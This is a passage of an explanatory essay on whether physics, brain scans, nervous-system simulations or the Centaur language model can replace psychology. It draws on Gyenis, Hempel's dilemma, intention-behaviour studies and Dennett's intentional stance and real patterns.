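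Gyenis considers the optimistic induction stronger than the pessimistic one because there is an explanation for the pattern. Physicists value the ability to tell situations apart, and are very unlikely to discard a theory completely if nothing else they accept can distinguish the same situations. Gyenis borrows from Norton the idea that an induction is only as good as the facts that back it, and cites Elay Shech's argument that no such fact backs the pessimistic induction. Gyenis gives less support for the historical premise itself, illustrating it with a few cases rather than surveying the major changes of theory one by one, and says that a full defence would take more space.

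Some changes in physics only look like losses. As Newton understood his physics, a solar system at rest in absolute space differs from one that drifts through it at a constant velocity. Physicists no longer recognize this difference, but no measurement could ever have revealed it, so the two descriptions always fitted the same regions. Similarly, Ptolemaic astronomers could describe a planet's path with an "equant", a point from which the planet appears to move at a steady rate, or with an extra epicycle instead. Gyenis counts these as two descriptions with the same empirical content. Astronomers may take a long time to notice such equivalences, but they can do so by studying their own theory, without waiting for its successor.

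### Has physics ever lost a distinction?

Philosophers use the term "Kuhn loss", after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, for a success of an old theory that its replacement lacks. Descartes taught that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets round the Sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction. Newton's law of gravity allows a planet to orbit either way, so his followers lost that explanation, but they could still distinguish a system in which all the planets go the same way from one in which a planet goes backwards.

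Gyenis holds that the alleged Kuhn losses fall into two groups. In some, as in this example, physicists lost an explanation but not the ability to predict. Others concern equations that physicists never discarded, such as Poiseuille's equation for the flow of a liquid through a narrow pipe, which they kept when the theories around it changed. Historians dispute many of the cases, so a real loss may still be found, but none of the known cases clearly refutes the premise.

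N-rays pose a different problem. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. The following year the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory, secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark, and found that the observers kept reporting the same results. Blondlot believed he could distinguish situations with N-rays from situations without them, but later physicists draw no such distinction.

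Gyenis answers that Blondlot's belief was unjustified because the observers took no precautions against seeing what they expected to see. Such precautions became standard statistical procedure only in the twentieth century, so requiring them of earlier physicists is somewhat anachronistic. But they do not depend on any theory of radiation, so a historian who judges past beliefs by them is not simply discarding whatever later physics rejects.

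Gyenis may not need this answer. Blondlot's observers said "brighter" on some occasions and not on others, and later physicists can distinguish those occasions by the words, just as they can distinguish two interviews. If the observers are part of the region, physicists have given up only Blondlot's explanation of why the reports differed. Refuting the historical premise would require two regions that earlier physicists distinguished correctly but that later physicists cannot distinguish, even by what the observers said and did.

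### Is it too easy to keep every distinction?

Since Gyenis counts every accepted theory as part of physics, losses are rare almost by definition. Suppose some distinction in Newtonian theory had turned out to be missing from general relativity. Physicists would probably have kept both theories, so physics as a whole would have lost nothing. They would have used each theory where it worked, as they now use general relativity for planets and quantum mechanics for atoms.

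So the optimistic induction gives little reason to think that each new theory is as good as the one before it. It mainly shows that physicists keep useful tools. Gyenis more or less accepts this, describing the pattern as a fact about the community of physicists. That is enough for the argument about psychology, because if physicists can still distinguish "yes" from "no" with an old theory of sound, they don't need to be able to do so with the newest theory of particles.

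Because physical duplicates are rare, the second step is even easier. If future physicists can tell apart any two actual rooms with people in them, they cannot have lost any distinction between such rooms. Like the claim that mental theories are dispensable now, the step is informative only if it also covers possible rooms.

Even on Gyenis's definition, physics is not quite guaranteed to keep every distinction. Physicists could abandon a theory under political pressure, or forget it after a catastrophe. The borders between disciplines also move. If physicists came to regard the study of sound as engineering and no longer counted its theories among their own, physics might lose the distinction between "yes" and "no", although nobody had forgotten anything. Gyenis could reply that a theory of sound is still physics whoever studies it, but would then need a test of what counts as physics other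 than what physicists accept. Stoljar left open the question of what counts as physics.

A more radical change in physics could affect the comparison itself, because Gyenis sorts space-time regions and a theory of quantum gravity might not include space-time at the basic level. But physicists require any such theory to yield the space-time of general relativity as an approximation. So future physicists should still be able to identify a region such as a kitchen over a ten-minute period, whatever they think it is made of.

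### Three possible futures

Gyenis least expects a future in which physicists lose a distinction that psychologists keep. There would then be two rooms that no accepted theory of physics could distinguish, even though "she is in pain" fits only one of them. Today's mental theories would become indispensable, and our best overall account of the world would have to mention pain, or something like it, to describe the difference.

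If a change in physics made a mental theory indispensable, what this revealed about minds would depend on how the change came about. If a government banned the theory of sound, psychologists could still hear a difference between two answers that physicists could not describe, but this would show only that physicists had lost some knowledge. A more interesting case is one where better physics shows that a supposed difference between two brains never existed. Psychologists who had relied on brain scans to find the difference would then have to give it up too, much as physicists gave up N-rays. A mental theory would become indispensable for a deeper reason only if psychologists could reliably tell the two people apart without depending on any difference that physics could describe.

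Physicists could also discover new physical differences that make a previously indispensable mental theory dispensable. This has arguably happened already. In 1700, people could distinguish two silent men by what each would say if asked whether he was in pain. Physicists had no instrument that could show a difference between the men's nerves, and did not know that nerves work electrically. Nineteenth-century physiologists learned to measure nerve currents, and their successors learned to record activity in the living brain.

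The imagined telepath would be a future case of the same kind if somebody discovered a physical field she was responding to. So future dispensability could be true even if present dispensability is false. But in that case Gyenis's argument would not establish future dispensability, because it starts from present dispensability.

In the remaining possible future, physicists adopt mental terms. Gyenis allows for this and compares it with temperature, which kept its place in physics although thermodynamics is dispensable. Pain might one day find a similar place, but Gyenis holds that theories of pain would still be dispensable.

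This is true, but possibly for an uninteresting reason. If physicists added all of psychology to physics, psychology would be dispensable simply because physics contained it. To find out whether the mental theory could be dropped, we have to set it aside and check whether the rest of physics still separates the same regions. Thermodynamics passes this test, thanks to statistical mechanics. A mental theory would probably pass it too, since today's physics contains no mental theory and, if Gyenis is right, already draws all the distinctions. But future physicists would have to preserve those distinctions in the non-mental part of physics. If they dropped their theory of sound because a new theory of pain also covered what people say, physics as a whole would still draw every distinction, but the theory of pain would have become indispensable.

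### Mental theories that do not exist yet

The argument covers only today's mental theories, because its first step applies only to them. Psychologists may invent measurements that nobody can now imagine, and a future theory that relied on them might distinguish between people whom today's physics cannot tell apart.

Gyenis gives an example from computer science. Suppose that physicists find a theory of quantum gravity and engineers use it to build a new kind of computer. Computer scientists could then distinguish a room with such a machine from one without it, but today's physics might have no description that fits the machine. In that case, their science would not be dispensable relative to today's physics, but it would presumably be dispensable relative to the physics of their own time, which would include quantum gravity.

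Gyenis expects the same of any future special science, for the reason that supports present dispensability. Whatever psychologists measure in the future, different results will presumably be different physical events according to the physics of their day. This is a fresh use of the argument from measurement, and owes nothing to the claim that physicists keep old distinctions. The four possible comparisons therefore have different support:

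| | Today's physics | Future physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's mental theories** | Dispensable, by the argument from measurement | Dispensable, if physicists also keep today's distinctions |
| **Future mental theories** | Possibly not dispensable | Dispensable, if future measurements still have physically different results |

The forecast that mental theories will stay dispensable is less certain for future theories than for today's. We can examine today's methods one by one, from interviews to scalp electrodes, and see that their results differ physically, but we can only extrapolate to methods that do not exist yet.

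### Should physicalists exclude minds from basic physics?

Whether mental theories stay dispensable does not settle whether physicalism is true, so philosophers who want to keep physicalism as a claim about what exists have looked for other ways out of Hempel's dilemma. Jessica Wilson proposed one in 2006. As Dahan (2019) reports in *There IS a Question of Physicalism*, Wilson holds that physicalists can refer to the complete physics of the future as long as they add that it will contain no fundamental mental properties. Physicalism then has a content that we can grasp now, namely that pains and beliefs must depend on things that are not themselves mental, whatever else future physicists discover.

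Dahan objects that physicalists have no business restricting what physics may contain. Earlier materialists did so when they insisted that matter is solid and inert and acts only on contact, and physicists proved them wrong on nearly every count. Dahan replaces the ban with a condition under which physicalism would be refuted:

1. Divide all large-scale objects into those with mental properties, such as people, and those without, such as tables and hurricanes.
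2. Look at the laws of the complete physics, once physicists have it.
3. If some of those laws are needed only for the objects with mental properties, physicalism is false.
4. If the same laws cover both groups, this test does not refute physicalism, even if the laws refer to something mental.

This would expose a "complete" physics that was just today's physics with a separate theory of psychology added. Dahan applies the same test to living and non-living things, and to things with and without emergent properties. Dahan counts physicalism as refuted if the laws divide in any of these ways.

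Integrated information theory illustrates how the two proposals differ. In Dahan's account, the theory treats integrated information as a quantity as basic as mass or charge, and identifies it with consciousness. If physicists confirmed this, Wilson's condition would make physicalism false. On Dahan's test, whether physicalism was false would depend on whether physicists needed the new laws to explain rocks and tables as well as brains. If they did, physicalism would survive even though consciousness would be a basic feature of the world. Dahan concedes that the dualist could then also claim to have been right.

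That concession is awkward, because a definition of physicalism ought to distinguish it from its best-known rival. Wilson's condition does this without restricting physicists. They may put whatever they like into their theories, but if they find basic minds, physicalists will have to admit they were wrong. Dahan's test also has a gap. Electromagnetic laws matter for charged objects and not for uncharged ones, yet nobody thinks this refutes physicalism. Dahan excludes such cases by requiring that the division follow some property that seems non-physical. The test therefore relies on a prior idea of what seems physical, which is what Hempel's dilemma called into question.

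Neither proposal is a reliable guide to whether theories of the mind can be dropped. If Broad was right and special forces act only in living brains, Dahan would count physicalism as refuted, because some laws would apply only to things with minds. But such forces would not make psychology indispensable.

### Does dualism face the same dilemma?

Firt and colleagues argue that Hempel's dilemma is no reason to prefer dualism, because a version of it applies to any revisable theory that explains what we observe by a hidden "deep structure." They illustrate this with Einstein's distinction between "constructive" and "principle" theories. Constructive theories explain phenomena by their hidden constituents, as the kinetic theory of gases explains heat by moving molecules. Principle theories start from general observed facts, as thermodynamics starts from the fact that nobody has built a perpetual-motion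 machine. The dilemma applies most clearly to constructive theories. Today's versions are probably false in some respects, and nobody knows what will replace them.

Dualists who try to explain what minds are and how they are connected with brains have a constructive theory, which is as open to revision as physics. Dualists who give no details escape the dilemma, but a theory that only calls the mind "ectoplasm", for example, explains nothing, and Firt and colleagues consider such theories too poor to be worth examining.

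Buzaglo replies that the dilemma comes in two versions and that dualists can largely avoid both. One version rests on the pessimistic induction. Physicists have often replaced hidden entities such as caloric, but have never had to give up boiling water, which is among the things they want to explain. Buzaglo suggests that pains and desires are more like boiling water than like caloric. A dualist can then take the idea of the mental from folk psychology, in which people say that someone jumped because of a sharp pain, without making claims about hidden structure. Buzaglo grants that dualists who posit souls, or who locate the mind in quantum processes, still face the dilemma.

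The other version rests on the unsolved problems of present-day physics. Buzaglo thinks that physicists who solve them will probably still speak of electrons and fields, or of something close to them, so future physics need not be wholly mysterious. The danger for physicalists is that it will include basic minds. That would prove them wrong, because they want to explain the mental by something else, but a dualist could welcome it. Folk psychology has hardly changed in thousands of years, and Buzaglo sees no sign that it will soon.

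Firt and colleagues had anticipated part of this, holding that all reports about the mind, including reports of one's own experience, depend on theories that could be mistaken. Buzaglo answers that the same is true of reports about stars and tables, which still count as observable. This seems right, but Buzaglo makes the defence conditional on eliminativism being false. If, as eliminativists hold, beliefs and pains are posits of an old theory of behaviour, the pessimistic induction applies to them as well.

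Dualism may also be unstable even if our idea of the mental is stable. Folk psychology includes the claim that people have pains, but as Buzaglo acknowledges, it is not in itself a dualist theory. Dualists add that pains are neither identical with anything physical nor wholly dependent on it. To state this they have to use the word "physical", so they again face Hempel's question about which physics they mean.

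## Do brain measurements or machine models already replace psychology in practice?

Nobody predicts what people will do by solving the equations of physics. The practical alternatives to psychology are brain scans, simulations of nervous systems and statistical models that learn from records of behaviour. Testing these alternatives can show whether we could already stop asking people what they want and intend without predicting their behaviour less accurately. The tests cannot settle Gyenis's claim, which is about physics and does not require anyone to predict anything. Even if brain scans predicted everything people do, only neuroscience, which is itself a special science, could replace psychology in practice.

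### How well do intentions predict behaviour?

Folk psychology implies that people tend to do what they intend to do. Psychologists test this by, for example, asking people how strongly they intend to exercise and later recording how much they exercised. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran pooled 422 such studies, with 82,107 participants. According to Prestwich (2015), intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour on average. McDermott (2016) gives the same result as a correlation of 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one (0.53² ≈ 0.28). If intentions and behaviour both follow a bell curve, someone with a stronger intention than average will do more than average about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 if intentions and behaviour were unrelated.

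Exercise seems harder to predict than most behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 109 samples with 47,548 people, found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and exercise, which accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts the gap at 48 per cent and attributes it to people who intend to be active and then are not. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports a later estimate of 47.6 per cent and adds that very few people exercised without intending to. An intention not to exercise therefore predicts behaviour more reliably than an intention to exercise.

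Intentions could correlate with behaviour without causing it. Someone who has run every Sunday for years will both intend to run next Sunday and do it, perhaps from habit alone. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatment raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so about 75 per cent of treated participants had stronger intentions than the average untreated person, but only about 64 per cent did more of the intended behaviour. Even the change in behaviour may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment can change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching a skill.

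This leaves most of the variation for a rival to predict. But folk psychology isn't limited to one question about intentions. A friend who remembers how someone's last three gym memberships ended may well predict better than the questionnaire.

### Can a brain scan improve on asking?

In 2010 the neuroscientist Emily Falk and colleagues asked 20 people about their attitudes to sunscreen and their intentions to use it, and scanned their brains while presenting messages that recommended it. The more active a region in the middle of the prefrontal cortex was, the more people increased their use of sunscreen over the next week, with a correlation of 0.49. The region's activity predicted 23 per cent of the variation in behaviour change beyond what attitudes and intentions predicted. With only 20 people, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.77.

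Later work provides similar evidence. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* links activity in the same part of the brain during health messages to later changes in behaviour. *Individual Differences in Brain Responses* concludes that such measurements improve predictions "above and beyond traditional measures". But that improvement comes from using scans together with questionnaires, so it doesn't show that researchers could do without the questionnaires.

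Brain scans seem closer to replacing psychology when the aim is to forecast a market. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) asked 30 people in a scanner to decide whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in two brain regions predicted each person's choices. Activity in one of them, the nucleus accumbens, also forecast how the projects fared online weeks later, while the participants' own choices did not. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists similar forecasts for music clips, advertisements, microloan appeals and news summaries. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* reports two more recent studies in which forecasts from brain activity still worked when the people in the scanner differed demographically from the people in the market.

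These studies use a small group of people to forecast the choices of a larger group of strangers. Brain scans are compared with the small group's own choices, which are easier to beat than a survey of the actual buyers. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* also found that choices forecast the market better when the participants resembled the people in it, so a company that can survey its own customers may gain little from brain scans. The researchers still explain their results in mental terms, suggesting that people's first emotional reactions to an offer are more alike than the considerations that follow.

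Scans do much worse at revealing people's lasting traits. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, 2022) used scans of about 50,000 people to look for links between the brain and scores on cognitive tests and mental health questionnaires. The typical correlation between one brain measurement and one score was about 0.01, and the largest that held up in a separate sample was 0.16. Many earlier studies had scanned only a few dozen people, so chance had probably inflated their stronger correlations.

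Other researchers replied that studies do not always need thousands of people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, recommend combining signals from across the brain into a single prediction instead of testing each location separately. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, favour better designs, such as scanning the same people more than once. Both methods make results easier to reproduce, but a reproducible link can still be too weak to replace an interview.

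The findings of Marek and colleagues are a reason to be wary of any correlation from 20 people. They don't refute Falk's, though, since a brain's response to a message about sunscreen may reveal more about sunscreen use than its structure or resting activity. The same findings also show how much this research depends on psychology. When researchers check a scan against a questionnaire, they treat the questionnaire as the standard, so even a perfect scan would give them only what they could have learned by asking.

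### Simulating a nervous system from its wiring

A more ambitious approach is to map a whole nervous system and simulate it on a computer. The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious place to start because it has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. But the map alone is not enough. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The responses often differed from what they expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to. The map also omits the strengths of the connections, so when programmers built a simulated worm in 2024 that wriggles towards simulated food, they had to adjust those strengths until the activity looked realistic.

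In 2024, biologists finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which contains about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model by treating every neuron as the same simple device, which fires once it has received enough signals. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part in feeding. The researchers also used the model to identify neurons that a fly uses to clean its antennae.

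Both are short routes from a sensation to a simple movement. The model leaves out the hormones and other chemicals that change with a fly's condition, so it cannot predict that a hungry fly will take sugar that a full one ignores. Biologists who want to predict whether a fly will eat still do better to find out how hungry it is. The model also doesn't learn. Nobody has mapped a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

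### A language model that learned from ten million choices

The best evidence that a machine can make better predictions than psychologists' own theories comes from Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. A language model is a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The team started with Meta's Llama model and trained it further on Psych-101, their collection of records from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session in plain English. A typical line describes a tree that the participant could plant, the key she pressed and the points she won.

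Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. At each step Centaur received the record of the session so far and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. Its score was

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(the choice the participant actually made)

where *n* is the number of choices. A lower score is better. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training, and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. One was prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risky gains and losses. They also tried experiments that were not in the training data:

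| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave each choice people actually made a probability of 64 per cent, and 0.56 if it gave each one 57 per cent. The margin is modest but consistent, since Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

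The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models. Binz and colleagues gave each of them a single set of parameters for all participants, but psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In the test with a third option, the psychologists' model also had to use parameters from a task with only two options.

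Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models on Psych-101 and found that one with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could do about as well as Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. However, the larger models were clearly better on eighteen unfamiliar experiments.

Centaur's makers have since assembled a larger collection, with 208,021 participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues report that Centaur's extra training also improved its predictions on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. They also found that giving other language models personal details about participants, such as age, nationality, diagnosis and questionnaire results, made almost no difference to how well the models predicted each person's choices.

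### Does Centaur rely on a shortcut?

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left key five times may well press it again. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with a command to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, Centaur still beat those models on two tasks. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

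The misleading command is weak evidence for that conclusion. Centaur had to predict a participant's choices, and in the record the participant was not pressing J every time. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the participant is ignoring. The results when Centaur was given only past choices are harder to explain away, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside expert who notes that four tasks cannot refute the whole approach.

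Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight of their own smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when some information is missing:

*R* = (ln *k* − score with information missing) / (ln *k* − score with everything)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score for guessing. Without the instructions, *R* was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet cut the instructions to a minimum and also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", *R* fell to −0.12, worse than guessing. With little more than the past choices left, *R* was −0.26. So on most tasks, models trained the way Centaur was use what happened in the experiment, even if past choices are enough on a few.

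Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a series of choices. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of two options pays off more often, until the odds suddenly reverse. A program that repeats the player's last choice is right most of the time, because players seldom switch. But if the program plays alone, it stays with the first option long after a person would have noticed the change.

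When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play alone, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched at all. In another task, people explored more when they had more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on the same task, an average of 54.12 points compared with 52.78, so it can match people's earnings while playing differently. These differences limit Centaur's use as a replacement for psychology, because someone planning a new clinic has no record of how patients behaved there and would need the model to generate their choices from the start.

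Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind at all. O'Grady (2025) reports that it can recall more digits and react faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same method could fit almost any regular data, including data from creatures whose memories became easier to recall as time passed. A theory of human memory should rule out that pattern. The paper criticises Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition", though the behaviourists would have welcomed such a model.

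### Has Centaur done without folk psychology?

Centaur contains no explicit theory of beliefs and desires, but its training text contains everyday mental terms. In Psych-101, participants read instructions to "learn" a rule, for example, or which trees grow best in a garden. Most of the remaining text describes what appeared, which key the participant pressed and what she won. Since Oh and Gobet's models kept most of their advantage without the instructions, the mental terms in the experiments themselves probably contribute little.

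The text Llama learned from earlier may matter more. Before training on Psych-101, Llama scored 0.58 on the main test, almost as well as the psychologists' models. It could use the participants' earlier choices, but it had also learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, in which people often explain one another by what they want, fear and believe. If Llama's predictions depend on patterns in those explanations, Centaur has absorbed folk psychology rather than replaced it. Craig's method for removing mental terms has a similar weakness, because it needs the original theory to produce the replacement.

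One could test this by training a network from scratch on text that contains no mental terms, then measuring how well it predicts what people do in unfamiliar experiments. Binz and colleagues suggest a similar approach, training new kinds of network on Psych-101 alone. Success on familiar experiments would not be enough, since even very small models predict those well.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a psychological theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted some choices that this theory missed, in which people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore changed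 the theory to one in which people weigh both considerations together. This lowered the theory's score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5.

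## What would be lost if physics replaced psychology?

Even Centaur has to be trained on records of what people chose. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers a rival to psychology that uses only physics, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested as an objection. Martians land on Earth who are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. On Wall Street they see only particles, not brokers or bids, yet they can work out days in advance which closing figure for the Dow Jones index a machine will print. The objection is that if the Martians don't need the idea of belief, perhaps people are believers only to observers who are less able to predict behavior from physics.

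Dennett replies with the example of a broker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords will move. But the broker could have dialled with another finger or spoken hoarsely, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Similarly, a patient who intends to be at the dentist's at three can walk, cycle or take the bus, and will still get there. Dennett holds that Martians who fail to notice that these different movements lead to the same result have missed a perfectly objective pattern.

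The Martians could calculate what would have happened in any one variation, such as the broker using a different finger or a different voice, but the variations are endless. To state the result for all of them in one sentence, they would need a term for what the variations have in common, and "ordering 500 shares" is not a term of physics.

### The intentional stance

The Martians do without what Dennett calls the "intentional stance". To adopt it towards a person, you assume that the person is rational, and work out what they ought to believe given what they have seen and what they ought to want given their needs. You then predict that they will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Dennett contrasts this with two other stances. In the "physical stance", you predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the "design stance", you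 assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it will no longer work as designed, and you have to use the physical stance.

Dennett then imagines a contest. A human and a Martian both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says hello to someone she calls "dear", repeats that he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. Dennett points out that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human is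 already treating the human as someone with beliefs.

The human and the Martian make the same prediction, so they are equally accurate, but the Martian needs more calculation. The intentional stance also gives less detail. We may be able to use it to predict that a politician will side with the unions, but not which words the politician will use in a speech. Dennett regards this vagueness as a strength, because the human's prediction would still have come true if the traffic had been different, whereas the Martian would have had to start the calculation again.

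### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to make the idea of a pattern precise. He shows six pictures, labelled A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, repeating ten black dots and then ten white ones along each row to make five black bars. It also added random errors, at a rate that differed between most of the pictures.

You can send someone any picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. You can also say "five black bars, with these exceptions" and identify the dots that break the pattern. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of this kind is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

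Dennett gives only the error rates, but one can calculate the savings. If *k* dots break the pattern, there are "900 choose *k*" possible sets of exceptions. Numbering these sets and sending the right number takes log₂(900 choose *k*) bits, and another 10 bits are enough to say what *k* is:

| Picture | Dots that break the pattern | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 80 |
| B | 10% | 428 |
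| A and C | 25% | 735 |
| E | 33% | 828 |
| F | 50% | 905 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a small, fixed number of extra bits. So the bars are a real pattern in the first five pictures but not in F, although the same program produced all six. The saving also depends on encoding the exceptions efficiently. Listing the position of each exception, at 10 bits apiece, would already save nothing on picture B.

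People often don't need to know the exceptions. "Bars with 25 per cent noise" describes both A and C, although the two pictures differ in many dots. Folk psychology similarly leaves out details, since "she kept her appointment" applies whichever route she took.

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder on each bet. Both may get rich, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. A neuroscientist who can predict some of the times people don't do what they intend is like Brown, while a friend who relies on their intentions is like Jones.

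The short description of a picture, including its exceptions, contains the same information as the list of 900 dots. It is more useful only because it is shorter and suggests what to expect beyond the edge of the picture. The Martians don't need those suggestions, because they can use the laws of physics to predict what they haven't observed.

### Facts that nobody can derive by a general method

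Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. That rule is the whole physics of the game. Yet people who watch it soon start talking about "gliders", groups of five cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four ticks, and "eaters", which destroy gliders.

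In principle, you could build a computer that plays chess from gliders and eaters in the Game of Life. The pattern would need about ten trillion cells. You could predict the computer's next move by calculating the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by looking for the best move on the chessboard.

Both methods are available here, but no general method exists for some questions about the Game of Life, because its patterns can carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs for ever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs for ever". Either output would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

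Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, transferred this result to a model that physicists use for magnets, the Ising lattice. It is a grid of "spins", each 0 or 1, that interact only with their neighbours. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life that can carry out any computation.
2. Design a block of spins that has its lowest energy only when the spins along one edge follow from those along the opposite edge by the rule of the game.
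3. Tile an infinite plane with such blocks, so that each layer represents the next tick.
4. Use a magnetic field to fix the first row of spins, which represents the start of the game.
5. Add large blocks whose spins are all 0 or all 1, depending on whether one cell of the game is off or on.

At the lowest energy, the magnetization of the lattice (the proportion of spins that are 1) then depends almost entirely on how many cells are on over the whole history of the game. With a general method for calculating the magnetization, we could therefore answer questions that no program can answer. Similar results hold for quantum systems. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes a 2015 proof that no general method can determine whether an infinite two-dimensional system of quantum spins is "gapless", which roughly means that arbitrarily little energy can excite it.

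The magnetization still supervenes on the microscopic facts, since two such lattices can differ in magnetization only if their blocks or first rows differ. So the physical facts can determine the answer to a question even though no procedure could give the answer in every case. Inferring from "physics makes psychology dispensable" that psychological facts could be calculated from physical ones therefore requires a further assumption.

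For people, though, the further assumption is probably true in principle. The proof needs an infinite lattice, and Gu and colleagues admit that most scientists would expect any finite system with finite energy to be computable. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) similarly finds that, for a finite system and a fixed period, a finite search can determine which large-scale descriptions will become relevant. But that search can still be too large to carry out. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in about 52 trillion. A brain has a finite number of neurons, so undecidability doesn't guarantee that psychology will still be needed, but the size of the calculation may make it necessary.

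### When further physical detail makes no difference

The broker's fingers are irrelevant to the market once we know what order the broker placed. Philosophers call this relation "screening off". Suppose researchers ask 400 patients whether they intend to keep an appointment, and also measure whether activity in some region of the brain is high or low. The numbers here are invented:

| Patients | Number | Kept the appointment | Share |
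|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to go, high activity | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Intended to go, low activity | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Did not intend to go, high activity | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Did not intend to go, low activity | 160 | 16 | 10% |

Someone who knew only about brain activity would find it useful, since 148 of the 200 patients with high activity kept the appointment (74 per cent) and only 52 of the 200 with low activity did (26 per cent). But for someone who knows what the patients intend, the scan adds nothing:

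P(goes | intends to go, high activity) = P(goes | intends to go) = 0.9

The philosopher James Woodward uses a causal version of this idea, which he calls "conditional irrelevance". Suppose we could change the brain activity without changing the intention. If no such change would affect whether the patient goes, the activity is irrelevant conditional on the intention. Woodward's version depends on what would happen if someone intervened, which a table of observed frequencies cannot show by itself.

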